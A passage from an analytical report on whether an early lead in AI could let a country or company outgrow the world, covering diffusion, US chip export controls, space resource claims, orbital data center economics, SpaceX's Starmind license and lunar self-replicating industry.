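before it has 99% of the total. Starting from 60 against 40, that means growing about 200-fold. Starting from 50.5 against 49.5, it means growing almost 5,000-fold. An alliance with a bare majority could run into the limits of growth long before it left everyone else behind.

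Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs, with advanced chips as the clearest case. Davidson replies that the leader could accept a temporary loss. If ending trade suddenly cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. Making up that loss would take about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if output doubles every year and seven weeks if it doubles every month. The leader could also separate from its suppliers gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserve its lead.

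Davidson's example assumes that the loss is the same everywhere, but it might not be. A bloc that kept ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, would lose much less than one that didn't. ASML also has a monopoly, so if the leading AI company is only six months ahead and offers poor terms, ASML could wait and deal with the runner-up.

The winners might also worry about being left behind later. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that no bloc forms at all. Davidson doubts that this would stop them. A shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a breakaway. Members might also take the risk, or use AI to make promises they can't later break.

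### How quickly others could copy the leader

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others through trade, copying, hiring or theft. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century. AI has spread this way too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce by publishing a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to work out an answer.

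To keep its technology from spreading abroad, a government would have to forbid sales that make its own country richer. When an American company sells an advanced robot to a German one, both gain, but German engineers can also take the robot apart and learn from it. The seller has no reason to take this into account. Davidson thinks the US government would need to ban many such deals, and that shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans. He considers a determined effort to stop the spread more likely if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI, or if an alliance wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

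Davidson's example of American AI directing workers in German factories shows how hard diffusion would be to block. If those factories made robots, the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there too. Each generation would therefore be spread around the world much as the old factories were.

Germany could tax this production and German engineers could study it, even if Americans owned most of it. American companies might try to keep control by buying up foreign factories or by instructing their AI not to help anyone copy the products. Davidson leaves open how well either would work.

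Diffusion might slow down, however, once AI does the research. This argument goes back to *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), and critics have since used it against Davidson's objection. People would still leak, spy and change jobs at human speed. Suppose AI makes research in the leading country run 100 times as fast as normal, and a foreign company needs a year to take apart a new product and reproduce it. By the time it succeeds, the leader will have made a century's worth of progress at the normal pace. Hardly any people would know the leader's secrets, so there would also be fewer to steal from them. A company could probably stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop thousands of employees.

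Davidson answers that the copying company would have AI too. A copier starts with more clues than an inventor, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. If AI makes the copier's work 50 times faster, the year of copying takes about a week, and the leader makes only two years of progress in that time. Davidson accepts that copying could be too slow to matter if the copier's AI is much worse than the leader's. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether other countries can build or rent AI nearly as good as the leader's.

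Rockets suggest that technology can spread slowly even without much secrecy. US export controls, which treat rocket technology like weapons, can't be the main reason for the slow spread, since Blue Origin is also American and took almost as long as China to land a booster. AI could help a rival reconstruct a design, but the rival would still need experience building and flying it.

### A six-month head start

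How much industry the United States gained from reaching AGI first would depend on how long China took to catch up and how quickly factories could double in the meantime. In the simplest case,

growth during the head start = 2^(L/d)

L is the length of the head start and d is the doubling time of the leader's factories. The table assumes a six-month head start and 2024 manufacturing value added of $2.9 trillion for the United States and $4.7 trillion for China. It also assumes that China's output stays constant until its AI catches up.

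| Doubling time of factories | American growth in six months | American manufacturing afterwards ($ trillion) | Compared with China's $4.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 4.1 | Smaller |
| 6 months | 2 times | 5.8 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 11.6 | 2.5 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 186 | 40 times |

Davidson estimates that factories and machines would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that speed, a six-month lead would leave the United States slightly behind China in manufacturing. If being larger then made an economy grow faster, China would move further ahead. To catch up, the United States would need a lead of about eight months or the help of its allies' factories.

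The calculation is crude, because factories wouldn't all double at the same rate and converting the first ones might take months. But it shows how much the value of a few months' lead depends on the doubling time. If factories double every year, the advantage lies mostly with whoever starts with the most factories, but if they double every month, almost any head start in AI would outweigh China's present advantage.

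### What chip controls have achieved so far

The United States is already trying to extend its AI lead by restricting China's access to chips, through controls that have expanded unevenly since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the controls on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

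Washington also loosened some of its chip controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The US government takes 25% of the sales, but few may go through because American conditions have complicated approvals and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to buy H200s, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

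US chip controls had a large gap. They mostly restricted where a chip could go, not who could use it, so a company in Shenzhen could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

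A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule's purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule requires a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

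The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, or far fewer of its newest ones. The threshold is low, since companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites, because the rule adds up the sites' computing power.

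Morrison Foerster also reports that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips, whoever their customers are. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

The rule's commercial effects appeared within days. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes Asian operators looking for American customers for their chips. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* cites an industry insider who said that Nvidia had told partners it would temporarily stop sending servers to four Southeast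 Asian countries. Lenders were also slow to extend the loans of a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese customers.

It is too early to know how much the rule will slow Chinese AI, but two companies expect delays, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November and missed that date, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

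Chinese companies are also finding ways to cope with limited computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company says a new design lets the model perform like those with two to three trillion. China Money Network mentions a report that DeepSeek used thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China, though Nvidia called the claim far-fetched.

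Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading ones, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the H100. Their designers also compete with phone and car companies for production at SMIC. But an industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese companies would build new computing centers with domestic chips in 2027 even if it meant slower progress and lower returns. That would give Chinese chipmakers more customers and practice, so the controls could strengthen China's chip industry in the long run.

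If China lost the 23% of its computing power that is overseas, it would be set back by four and a half months, assuming its total would otherwise double every year. The real effect on AI training could be larger, because the rented chips are among the best Chinese companies can use, or smaller, because some data centers will get licenses.

After four years of controls, Chinese developers are evidently still within months of the best American models. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe that. So far the controls seem to have preserved the American lead without extending it from months to years.

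A longer AI lead would still add little to the launch lead as long as AI speeds up only part of the work on rockets. If AI makes rocket programs 1.8 times as fast, lengthening the AI lead from six months to a year adds less than three months to the launch lead. The controls also fall well short of the effort Davidson's argument requires. They limit one input for China and a few other countries, while American AI companies still sell their services to most of the world.

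### Whether a single company could do it

Diffusion is less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can refuse deals that would help its rivals copy it. Davidson therefore asks whether one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The company would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labor but would still need factories, machines and buildings.

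The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital, which is Davidson's rough figure of four times annual output. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for nine more months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. With a doubling time of three months, the company would end up with only $8 trillion. If its capital took a year to double, which is Davidson's own estimate for the period soon after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. At that rate it would take more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing in the meantime.

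Davidson thinks this probably won't happen, though he finds it "strikingly plausible". He later added that the nine months should start after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, not when the company first has AGI. By then the company's AI would be much better at designing robots and factories, so a very short doubling time would be easier to believe. The company would also have to keep the government from intervening while it built industrial power that it could put to military use.

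Existing companies could also slow the process. The fastest way to build new factories is to use the machines and knowledge that existing companies already have, but those companies may demand a large share of the gains or refuse to cooperate. An AI company could try to do without them, but replacing a supplier such as ASML would probably take many months even with much better AI, and the AI company in this example has only nine months.

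Overtaking SpaceX would take far less capital than outgrowing the world. Starship's development has cost on the order of $10 billion, about 1% of the trillion dollars in Davidson's example. A company with that trillion and plenty of capable robots could build rocket factories, test stands and launch pads on a scale that SpaceX couldn't match, without waiting for any doubling. It would still need permits and test flights, so catching up would take time. But if its robots could do the physical work, an AI leader could take over launch well before it had close to half of the world's industry.

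### Making a temporary lead permanent

A large lead in output might not last, because other countries could catch up by copying the leader once it reached the limits of technology. Even before they did, the lead might not give the leader control over them. The American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. An economy that is far enough ahead might develop defenses against nuclear weapons, though this is more speculative than the growth argument.

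Davidson separately argues that a country could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Most of these resources are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all other countries combined.

Suppose a country has a quarter of the Earth's resources, and better technology temporarily raises its share of world output to 90%. If it never expands into space, its share will fall back towards a quarter as others acquire the same technology. But if countries divide up the solar system while the country's share is at 90%, each taking resources in proportion to its output, the country will keep about 90% of everything even after the others catch up.

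Dividing resources in this way preserves the leader's share but doesn't raise it. A country with 60% of world output would take 60% of the solar system. To go from 60% to more than 90%, it would need a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which the first to arrive can take nearly everything. Other countries that foresaw this would have a strong reason to prevent it, although the leader might be able to reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. Davidson considers a winner-takes-all dynamic plausible but leaves the question open.

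However, countries might not divide space in proportion to their economic output. At first, how much a country can take depends on how much it can launch, and launch capacity is far more concentrated than output. If countries began to claim resources while SpaceX still carried most of the world's payload, the United States could take a much larger share than its share of world output, even if its economy had not grown faster than others. China or Europe would then have to catch up in rockets before the best sites were gone, and a better AI model would help them only to the extent that it sped up that work.

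## Data centers in orbit and whether a launch lead feeds an AI lead

A lead in launch could also turn into a lead in AI. AI developers need huge numbers of chips and the electricity to run them, and Musk has said space will be the cheapest place to put AI "within two years, maybe three". If he is right, developers will depend on companies that can launch their chips, which for now mostly means SpaceX.

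An orbital data center is a group of satellites that carry AI chips and run them on power from their own solar panels. SpaceX showed its first design, AI1, in June 2026. According to TechSpot (2026), the satellite spans 70 meters, more than a Boeing 747, and gives its chips 120 kilowatts of steady power. That is slightly less than one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips needs. Supplying one gigawatt, the scale of SpaceX's largest computing cluster on the ground, would take more than 8,000 of these satellites.

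### How an orbital data center works

The satellites would fly in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, so their panels would be in sunlight almost all the time. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a detailed cost study, estimates that a panel in this orbit would receive an average of 1,220 to 1,290 watts per square meter. A panel at an excellent site on Earth averages 270 to 410 watts per square meter because of night, weather and the atmosphere, so the panel in orbit yields three to five times as much energy. Higher multiples usually come from comparing it with a worse site on the ground.

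Cooling is harder than on Earth, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. The satellite has to pump its heat to large panels, which give it off as infrared light. Each side of a panel gives off

heat per square meter = εσT⁴

where ε is how well the surface radiates (0.92 for the white paint Forethought assumes), σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Because of the fourth power, warm radiators work much better than cold ones. After subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, a two-sided panel gets rid of 633 watts per square meter at 20°C and 866 watts at 40°C. AI1 would need roughly 140 to 190 square meters of radiator at those temperatures.

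SpaceWar gives a more pessimistic estimate of about 300 square meters for a rack of the same power. But its estimate of 800,000 square meters for a gigawatt works out to less than 100 square meters per rack, so the two figures are inconsistent.

In Forethought's model, radiators make up only 2% to 5% of the total cost, but they would have to shed 13 to 28 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station. Nobody has flown radiators that light on this scale. BCG (2026), a consulting firm, considers cooling and in-orbit maintenance the main bottlenecks and thinks launch is closer to being ready. The two disagree less than they seem to, because BCG rated how mature each technology is, while Forethought estimated what it would cost once it worked.

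Nobody would be there to make repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. On Earth, a technician replaces the broken part. In orbit a dead chip stays dead, and the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought uses Meta's experience to estimate a loss of 9% a year, so the share of chips that have failed after five years is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

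It therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware except the chips. This seems cautious if chips fail as often in orbit as on Earth, because the average loss over the five years would then be only about a fifth, but they may well fail more often in orbit.

Radiation could cause AI chips in orbit to malfunction. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google tested this risk by firing protons at one of its AI chips. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at nearly three times the dose Google expects over five years in orbit, but the chip had no permanent failure even at 20 times the expected dose. Radiation would also corrupt about one answer in three million. That rate would probably be acceptable to users, but the effect of such errors on training a model is unknown.

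Training in orbit also needs very fast connections between satellites, because thousands of chips work on the same calculation and exchange results at every step. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, and Google thinks it needs about 10,000. Its Project Suncatcher would fly the satellites very close together, because a laser beam spreads out and the power received falls with the square of the distance. In Google's example, 81 satellites fly within a kilometer of a central one, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Google has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a laboratory bench, but nobody has flown a formation this large and tight.

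Running a finished model (inference) is much easier to do in orbit than training one, since each request can go to a different satellite. Forethought expects early orbital data centers to do only inference. They would still help with training, because each request answered in orbit frees chips on the ground, and much of modern training consists of a model making many attempts at a task, which is itself inference.

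### The launch cost at which orbit pays

Sunlight in orbit is free, so the cost of space power depends mostly on the cost of launching the panels. Forethought estimates that one kilowatt of continuous power takes about 17.6 kilograms of solar array of the kind Starlink uses, which costs about $1,200 to make. On the ground, a solar plant with batteries, and a gas turbine for bad weather, costs about $5,590 for the same kilowatt. The two are equal when

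$1,198 + 17.56c = $5,590

which gives a launch cost c of $250 per kilogram. At about $50 per kilogram, space solar would be cheaper than any current source on Earth. Forethought puts today's launch cost at about $1,500.

The $250 threshold makes orbit look too good because it compares only what the two plants cost to build. The one on the ground can last for 20 years or more, while the satellites last only about five. Forethought's comparison of whole data centers accounts for this by spreading the cost of buildings and power plants over 20 years. In that comparison, orbit breaks even at about $100 per kilogram. The table gives the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years.

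| Data center | Chips and servers ($ billion) | Everything else ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 25.6 | 12.0 | 37.6 |
| Ground, own solar and gas | 25.6 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Ground, own solar and batteries | 25.6 | 16.9 | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 25.6 | 22.6 | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 25.6 | 9.4 | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 25.6 | 4.7 | 30.3 |

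Chips make up most of a data center's cost and are priced the same in orbit as on the ground, so moving to orbit can save only part of the remaining cost. Compared with the cheapest option on the ground, orbit saves about 5% at a launch price of $100 per kilogram and 18% at $50. The $50 case also assumes equipment 54% lighter than on the ground, so cheaper launch accounts for only part of the 18% saving.

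Assuming a five-year replacement cycle may also bias the comparison toward orbit. On the ground, an owner can keep old chips running for as long as they earn more than their electricity costs, but chips in orbit are lost when the satellite reaches the end of its life, even if they still work.

Forethought expects Starship's launch cost to fall to about $93 per kilogram once each stage has flown ten times, and to $51 after 25 flights, assuming a payload of 150 tons. With the 100 tons SpaceX designed the current version to lift, the cost would be about $140 after ten flights per stage, and reaching $50 would take about 50 flights. SpaceX has not yet reflown a Ship, the rocket's upper stage.

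### Estimates from Google and from skeptics

Google's researchers ask the narrower question of when launching a satellite would cost about as much as a data center's electricity. At $200 per kilogram, launching satellites like Starlink's would cost about $810 per kilowatt of power for each year of service, while American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt-year of electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so it is a weaker result than Forethought's.

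Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimate when launch might reach that price. SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. They start from the first Falcon Heavy, at about $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tons launched in total. Getting to $200 takes nearly ten more doublings:

1,800 × 0.8^9.85 ≈ 200

Those doublings add up to about 370,000 tons. Google's researchers calculate that this would take 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, or 180 a year until about 2035. Today's 100-ton version would need 360 to 370 flights a year. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of estimate depends heavily on its starting point. The trend also may not hold after a change to a completely different rocket.

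Skeptics' estimates are higher, but much of the difference comes from the launch cost they assume. Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* reports that a data center, not counting chips, costs about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, and attributes most of the gap to launch. This is compatible with Forethought's estimate, since its satellites would cost about $60 per watt to launch at today's price of $1,500 per kilogram. Everything except the chips would therefore cost more than four times as much in orbit, but Futurum adds that Nvidia's next systems may cost $100 per watt, and at that price the whole data center would cost about 50% more.

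Thunder Said Energy's *Data centers in space* estimates that a data center in orbit would cost about twice as much in total as one on Earth. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching the hardware for one AI chip would cost about $74,000 on a Falcon 9 and $1,600 at SpaceX's long-term target for Starship. On a Falcon 9, the launch would probably cost more than the chip.

No one seriously disputes that orbital data centers are uneconomic at today's launch prices. Whether they become economic depends mainly on how often each Starship can be reused. Before its share sale, SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing plans rely on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable.

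### How much computing Starship could lift

SpaceX is nonetheless planning on an enormous scale. Its prospectus gives a target of 100 gigawatts of new orbital computing a year by the late 2020s, according to Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026), an investor's newsletter. At 100 kilowatts per ton, that is

100,000,000 kilowatts / 100 kilowatts per ton = 1,000,000 tons a year

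or about 450 times what SpaceX launched in 2025. At 100 tons per flight it would take 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day, compared with the 145 a year that American agencies had cleared by early 2026.

These figures depend on how much computing fits into a ton. AI1 provides about 70 kilowatts per ton, according to TechSpot. Forethought is much more conservative. In its slow scenario, 1,095 flights put about four gigawatts into orbit, or about 24 kilowatts per ton if each flight carries 150 tons.

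| Computing power per ton | Mass for 100 gigawatts (million tons) | Flights per day | Added per year by 145 flights (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts (SpaceX's target) | 1.0 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 70 kilowatts (AI1) | 1.4 | 39 | 1.0 |
| 24 kilowatts (Forethought) | 4.2 | 114 | 0.35 |

The higher figures require much lighter satellites than SpaceX builds now. Forethought estimates that the solar arrays on the new Starlink V3 produce about 91 kilowatts per ton of array. A satellite using those arrays could not reach 100 kilowatts per ton of total weight, because the arrays alone would be too heavy. On AI1, the same arrays would make up about three quarters of the weight.

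SpaceX would also have to build the satellites. At 120 kilowatts each, adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 830,000 satellites a year, or about 2,300 a day. SpaceX launched eight or nine Starlinks a day in the first half of 2026.

Forethought forecasts that orbital data centers won't provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could plausibly account for much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and four gigawatts of data centers reach orbit in 2031, after perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers have opened on the ground. In its fast scenario, Starship is rapidly reusable by 2027 and soon makes more than 10,000 flights in a year, and up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. Starship began launching V3 satellites in 2026, as the fast scenario requires, but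 made only four flights in the first eleven months of that year.

The forecast assumes that no transformative AI arrives first, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, so it excludes the case that matters most for an AI lead. Forethought guesses that such AI could bring the move to orbit forward, since robots could build rockets and satellites faster. But a rush for rapid industrial growth might also delay the move, because burning oil and gas on Earth might be the quickest way to power more chips.

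### The Starmind license

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use in the United States, gave SpaceX a license for Starmind, a constellation of up to one million computing satellites. SpaceX had applied on 30 January (FCC, 2026). Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that the license is the first US authorization of its kind.

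The deadlines are generous. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists them:

| Deadline | Satellites SpaceX must have deployed |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

SpaceX says it could start deploying the satellites in 2028, but a single satellite launched by November 2033 would satisfy the license until November 2035, nine years after the FCC granted it. The FCC has normally given operators six years to deploy half of a constellation and nine to finish it. SpaceX must also report twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed and retired, but the license doesn't specify whether it has to launch all one million, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

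The license covers radio frequencies and orbits, but SpaceX still needs the FAA to approve far more launches. If all million licensed satellites were AI1s, they would supply 120 gigawatts, little more than a year's production at the pace in the prospectus. If each lasted five years, keeping the fleet at a million would require 200,000 replacements a year. At roughly two tons per satellite, that would take about ten Starship flights a day.

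Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed SpaceX's application, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Astronomers worry that the satellites will interfere with their observations, and others worry about collisions and the metal that satellites leave in the upper atmosphere when they burn up. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

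Thunder Said Energy considers debris the biggest potential obstacle, given the size of the solar arrays. Forethought is less concerned. Starlink satellites have had no confirmed failure from a debris strike in about 27,000 satellite-years, and they make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year. But AI1 would need at least 550 square meters of solar panels, more than twice the area of a V3's. A million such satellites would also be about 70 times as many as were working in orbit at the end of 2025, so Starlink's record is weak evidence about traffic that heavy.

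The license allows orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometers up, and radiation would be a bigger problem for chips in the higher ones. Forethought estimates that the radiation dose at 800 kilometers is around ten times the dose at 550. In Google's test, memory problems began at a dose that a satellite at 800 kilometers would receive in one or two years. The lower orbits are therefore more valuable, and SpaceX is the only American company with permission to put a computing constellation there. Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites and the startup Starcloud for 88,000.

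### Chips already in orbit

Computing in orbit is still tiny in scale. In November 2025 Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 chip on a 60-kilogram satellite and used it to run a Google language model, according to The Next Web. Google is preparing test satellites with Planet Labs, an Earth-imaging company. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a computer made for space, so companies without their own chip designers will be able to buy suitable hardware. SpaceX's rivals will therefore have the same access to Nvidia's chips as SpaceX does.

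China also started early. Its Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in orbit, which have run Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its builders said the satellites could together perform five quadrillion operations per second, roughly as many as two or three H100 chips. BCG reports that China plans a "space cloud" by 2030. China can build the satellites, but it won't have a rocket that could launch hundreds of thousands of them until the 2030s at the earliest.

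### When launch would give leverage over AI

SpaceX describes itself in its prospectus as "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale". Even if that's true, SpaceX would have little power over other AI developers as long as they could build data centers on the ground for a similar price.

SpaceX can charge only so much for launch before customers choose data centers on the ground. In Forethought's $100-per-kilogram case, a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 35,000 tons, judging by its radiator figures, and spare hardware brings the total to about 48,000 tons. Each extra $10 per kilogram therefore adds about half a billion dollars to the launch cost. Orbit is $1.8 billion cheaper than the ground in that case, so customers would choose the ground if SpaceX charged more than about $140 per kilogram.

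SpaceX could set launch prices so high that data centers in orbit would be worthwhile only for SpaceX itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that if Starship's parts each fly ten times, a launch might cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram, and customers might pay up to about $240 per kilogram if SpaceX kept its highest estimated profit margin. Rao's model of the launch market suggests that SpaceX would do something like this while its launches were scarce.

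SpaceX's own AI would gain only modestly from this. For the same money, it would get 5% more computing than a rival on the ground in Forethought's $100 case and 21% more in its $50 case. If leading developers double their computing every year, those gains equal between four weeks and a little over three months of growth. The larger gain would roughly make up for Grok's lag of two to three months in November, based on Musk's own forecast.

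Launch would matter far more if developers could no longer build enough on the ground. In the simplest case,

new AI computing per year = the smaller of C and G + O

Suppose factories make 100 gigawatts' worth of AI chips in a year. If the ground has room for 120 gigawatts of new data centers that year, orbit adds no computing capacity, because every chip can be used on the ground. If the ground has room for only 60 gigawatts and rockets can launch another 30, a third of the computing installed that year goes into orbit, and whoever controls the rockets can decide which developers get it.

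G could fall short in the United States. Projects finished in 2023 had waited a median of about five years for a grid connection, and by one count local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centers by mid-2025. But developers can get around the grid by building their own power plants. xAI opened a data center in Memphis in 122 days, partly by installing gas turbines. Generating power on site costs more than grid power in some places, but Forethought doesn't think permits or power are a hard limit yet.

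Forethought thinks that by the time Starship is ready, chips are more likely than launches to limit orbital data centers. SpaceX evidently worries about this too, since it has joined Tesla and Intel in a plan called Terafab. The long-term goal is to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year, but the partners haven't agreed on a schedule or a budget. Until SpaceX has its own factories, it has to compete for chips with companies that might want its rockets. At the prices Forethought uses, the chips and servers for one gigawatt cost $25.6 billion, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025. Buying enough for a hundred gigawatts each year would cost about $2.6 trillion a year.

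Orbit could also help an AI leader keep its secrets. Forethought expects theft to be much harder there because no employee or visitor can walk up to a satellite and copy a model's weights. Spies could still attack the ground stations or tamper with the hardware before launch. If theft is one of the main ways AI spreads, the added security might lengthen an AI lead by more than the cheaper power would.

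Orbital computing would help the United States more than China. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, so more power for chips would help it little. The United States has better access to chips, more trouble powering them, and the rockets to put them in orbit. If SpaceX met its target of 100 gigawatts a year, it would add nearly twice as much power in orbit each year as the growth in China's electricity demand in 2025. With 145 flights a year and satellites like AI1, the added power would equal less than 2% of that growth.

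## Whether launch from Earth still matters once factories in space can build more factories

Everything now in orbit went up on a rocket from Earth, so launch capacity limits what anyone can do there. That limit would loosen if mines and factories off Earth could make most of the parts for more mines and factories, because the industry could then keep growing with few launches or none. A launch lead would then give a head start of a few years, which a rival with faster-growing factories could eventually overcome. But as long as the factories need even a small share of their parts from Earth, launch capacity can still limit how fast they grow.

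### How machines could build an industry on the Moon

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) gives one of the most detailed plans, which starts with about 7.7 tons of machines on the Moon. Five small excavators dig up soil, a refinery extracts metal from it, and chemical plants make gases and plastics. Another machine makes solar cells. Eight 3D printers turn the materials into parts, and three humanoid robots assemble them. Together, the machines use 64 kilowatts and turn 20 kilograms of soil into about four kilograms of parts every hour.

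Lunar soil consists mostly of oxygen bound to silicon, iron, aluminum and other metals. Passing an electric current through molten soil separates the oxygen from the metal. Ice near the Moon's poles supplies hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, which are scarce in the soil.

The first set of machines is too small to copy itself, so it builds a cruder second generation from poor alloys, which makes each machine 2.5 times as heavy. Later generations refine better metals and make more of their own electronics.

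| Generation | Who runs the machines | Share of electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, mostly from Earth | None |
| 2 | People on Earth | Little or none |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 90%, but no chips |
| 4 | The machines, under close supervision | 95% |
| 5 | The machines, under loose supervision | 99%, including chips |
| 6 | The machines, almost alone | 100% |

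Twelve tons of equipment from Earth would grow into a 156-ton industry over about 20 years. With faster manufacturing and 41 tons from Earth, the industry would reach 40,000 tons.

These results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. Metzger and colleagues assume half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) recalculates the first set's output. On the original assumptions, it is 24.5 tons a year, enough to build the second generation, which would weigh about 19 tons, in nine months. Output falls to 2.24 tons a year, and the build time rises to more than eight years, if the printers make 0.1 kilograms an hour, the solar panels have sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection. Casting parts in molds would be faster, and Metzger and colleagues think it could easily reach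 a kilogram an hour.

The same 2026 paper gives a general condition for growth:

growth rate = βu − δ

Here u is the tons of new plant that each ton of existing plant makes in a year, β is the share of that output used for expansion, and δ is the share of existing plant that wears out each year. Suppose a ton of plant makes half a ton of new plant a year, 80% of the output goes into expansion, and 10% of the plant wears out each year. The industry then grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and doubles in about 2.3 years. If better robots raise u from 0.5 to 1, the rate rises to 0.7 and the doubling time falls to about one year. If u falls below 0.125, the industry shrinks.

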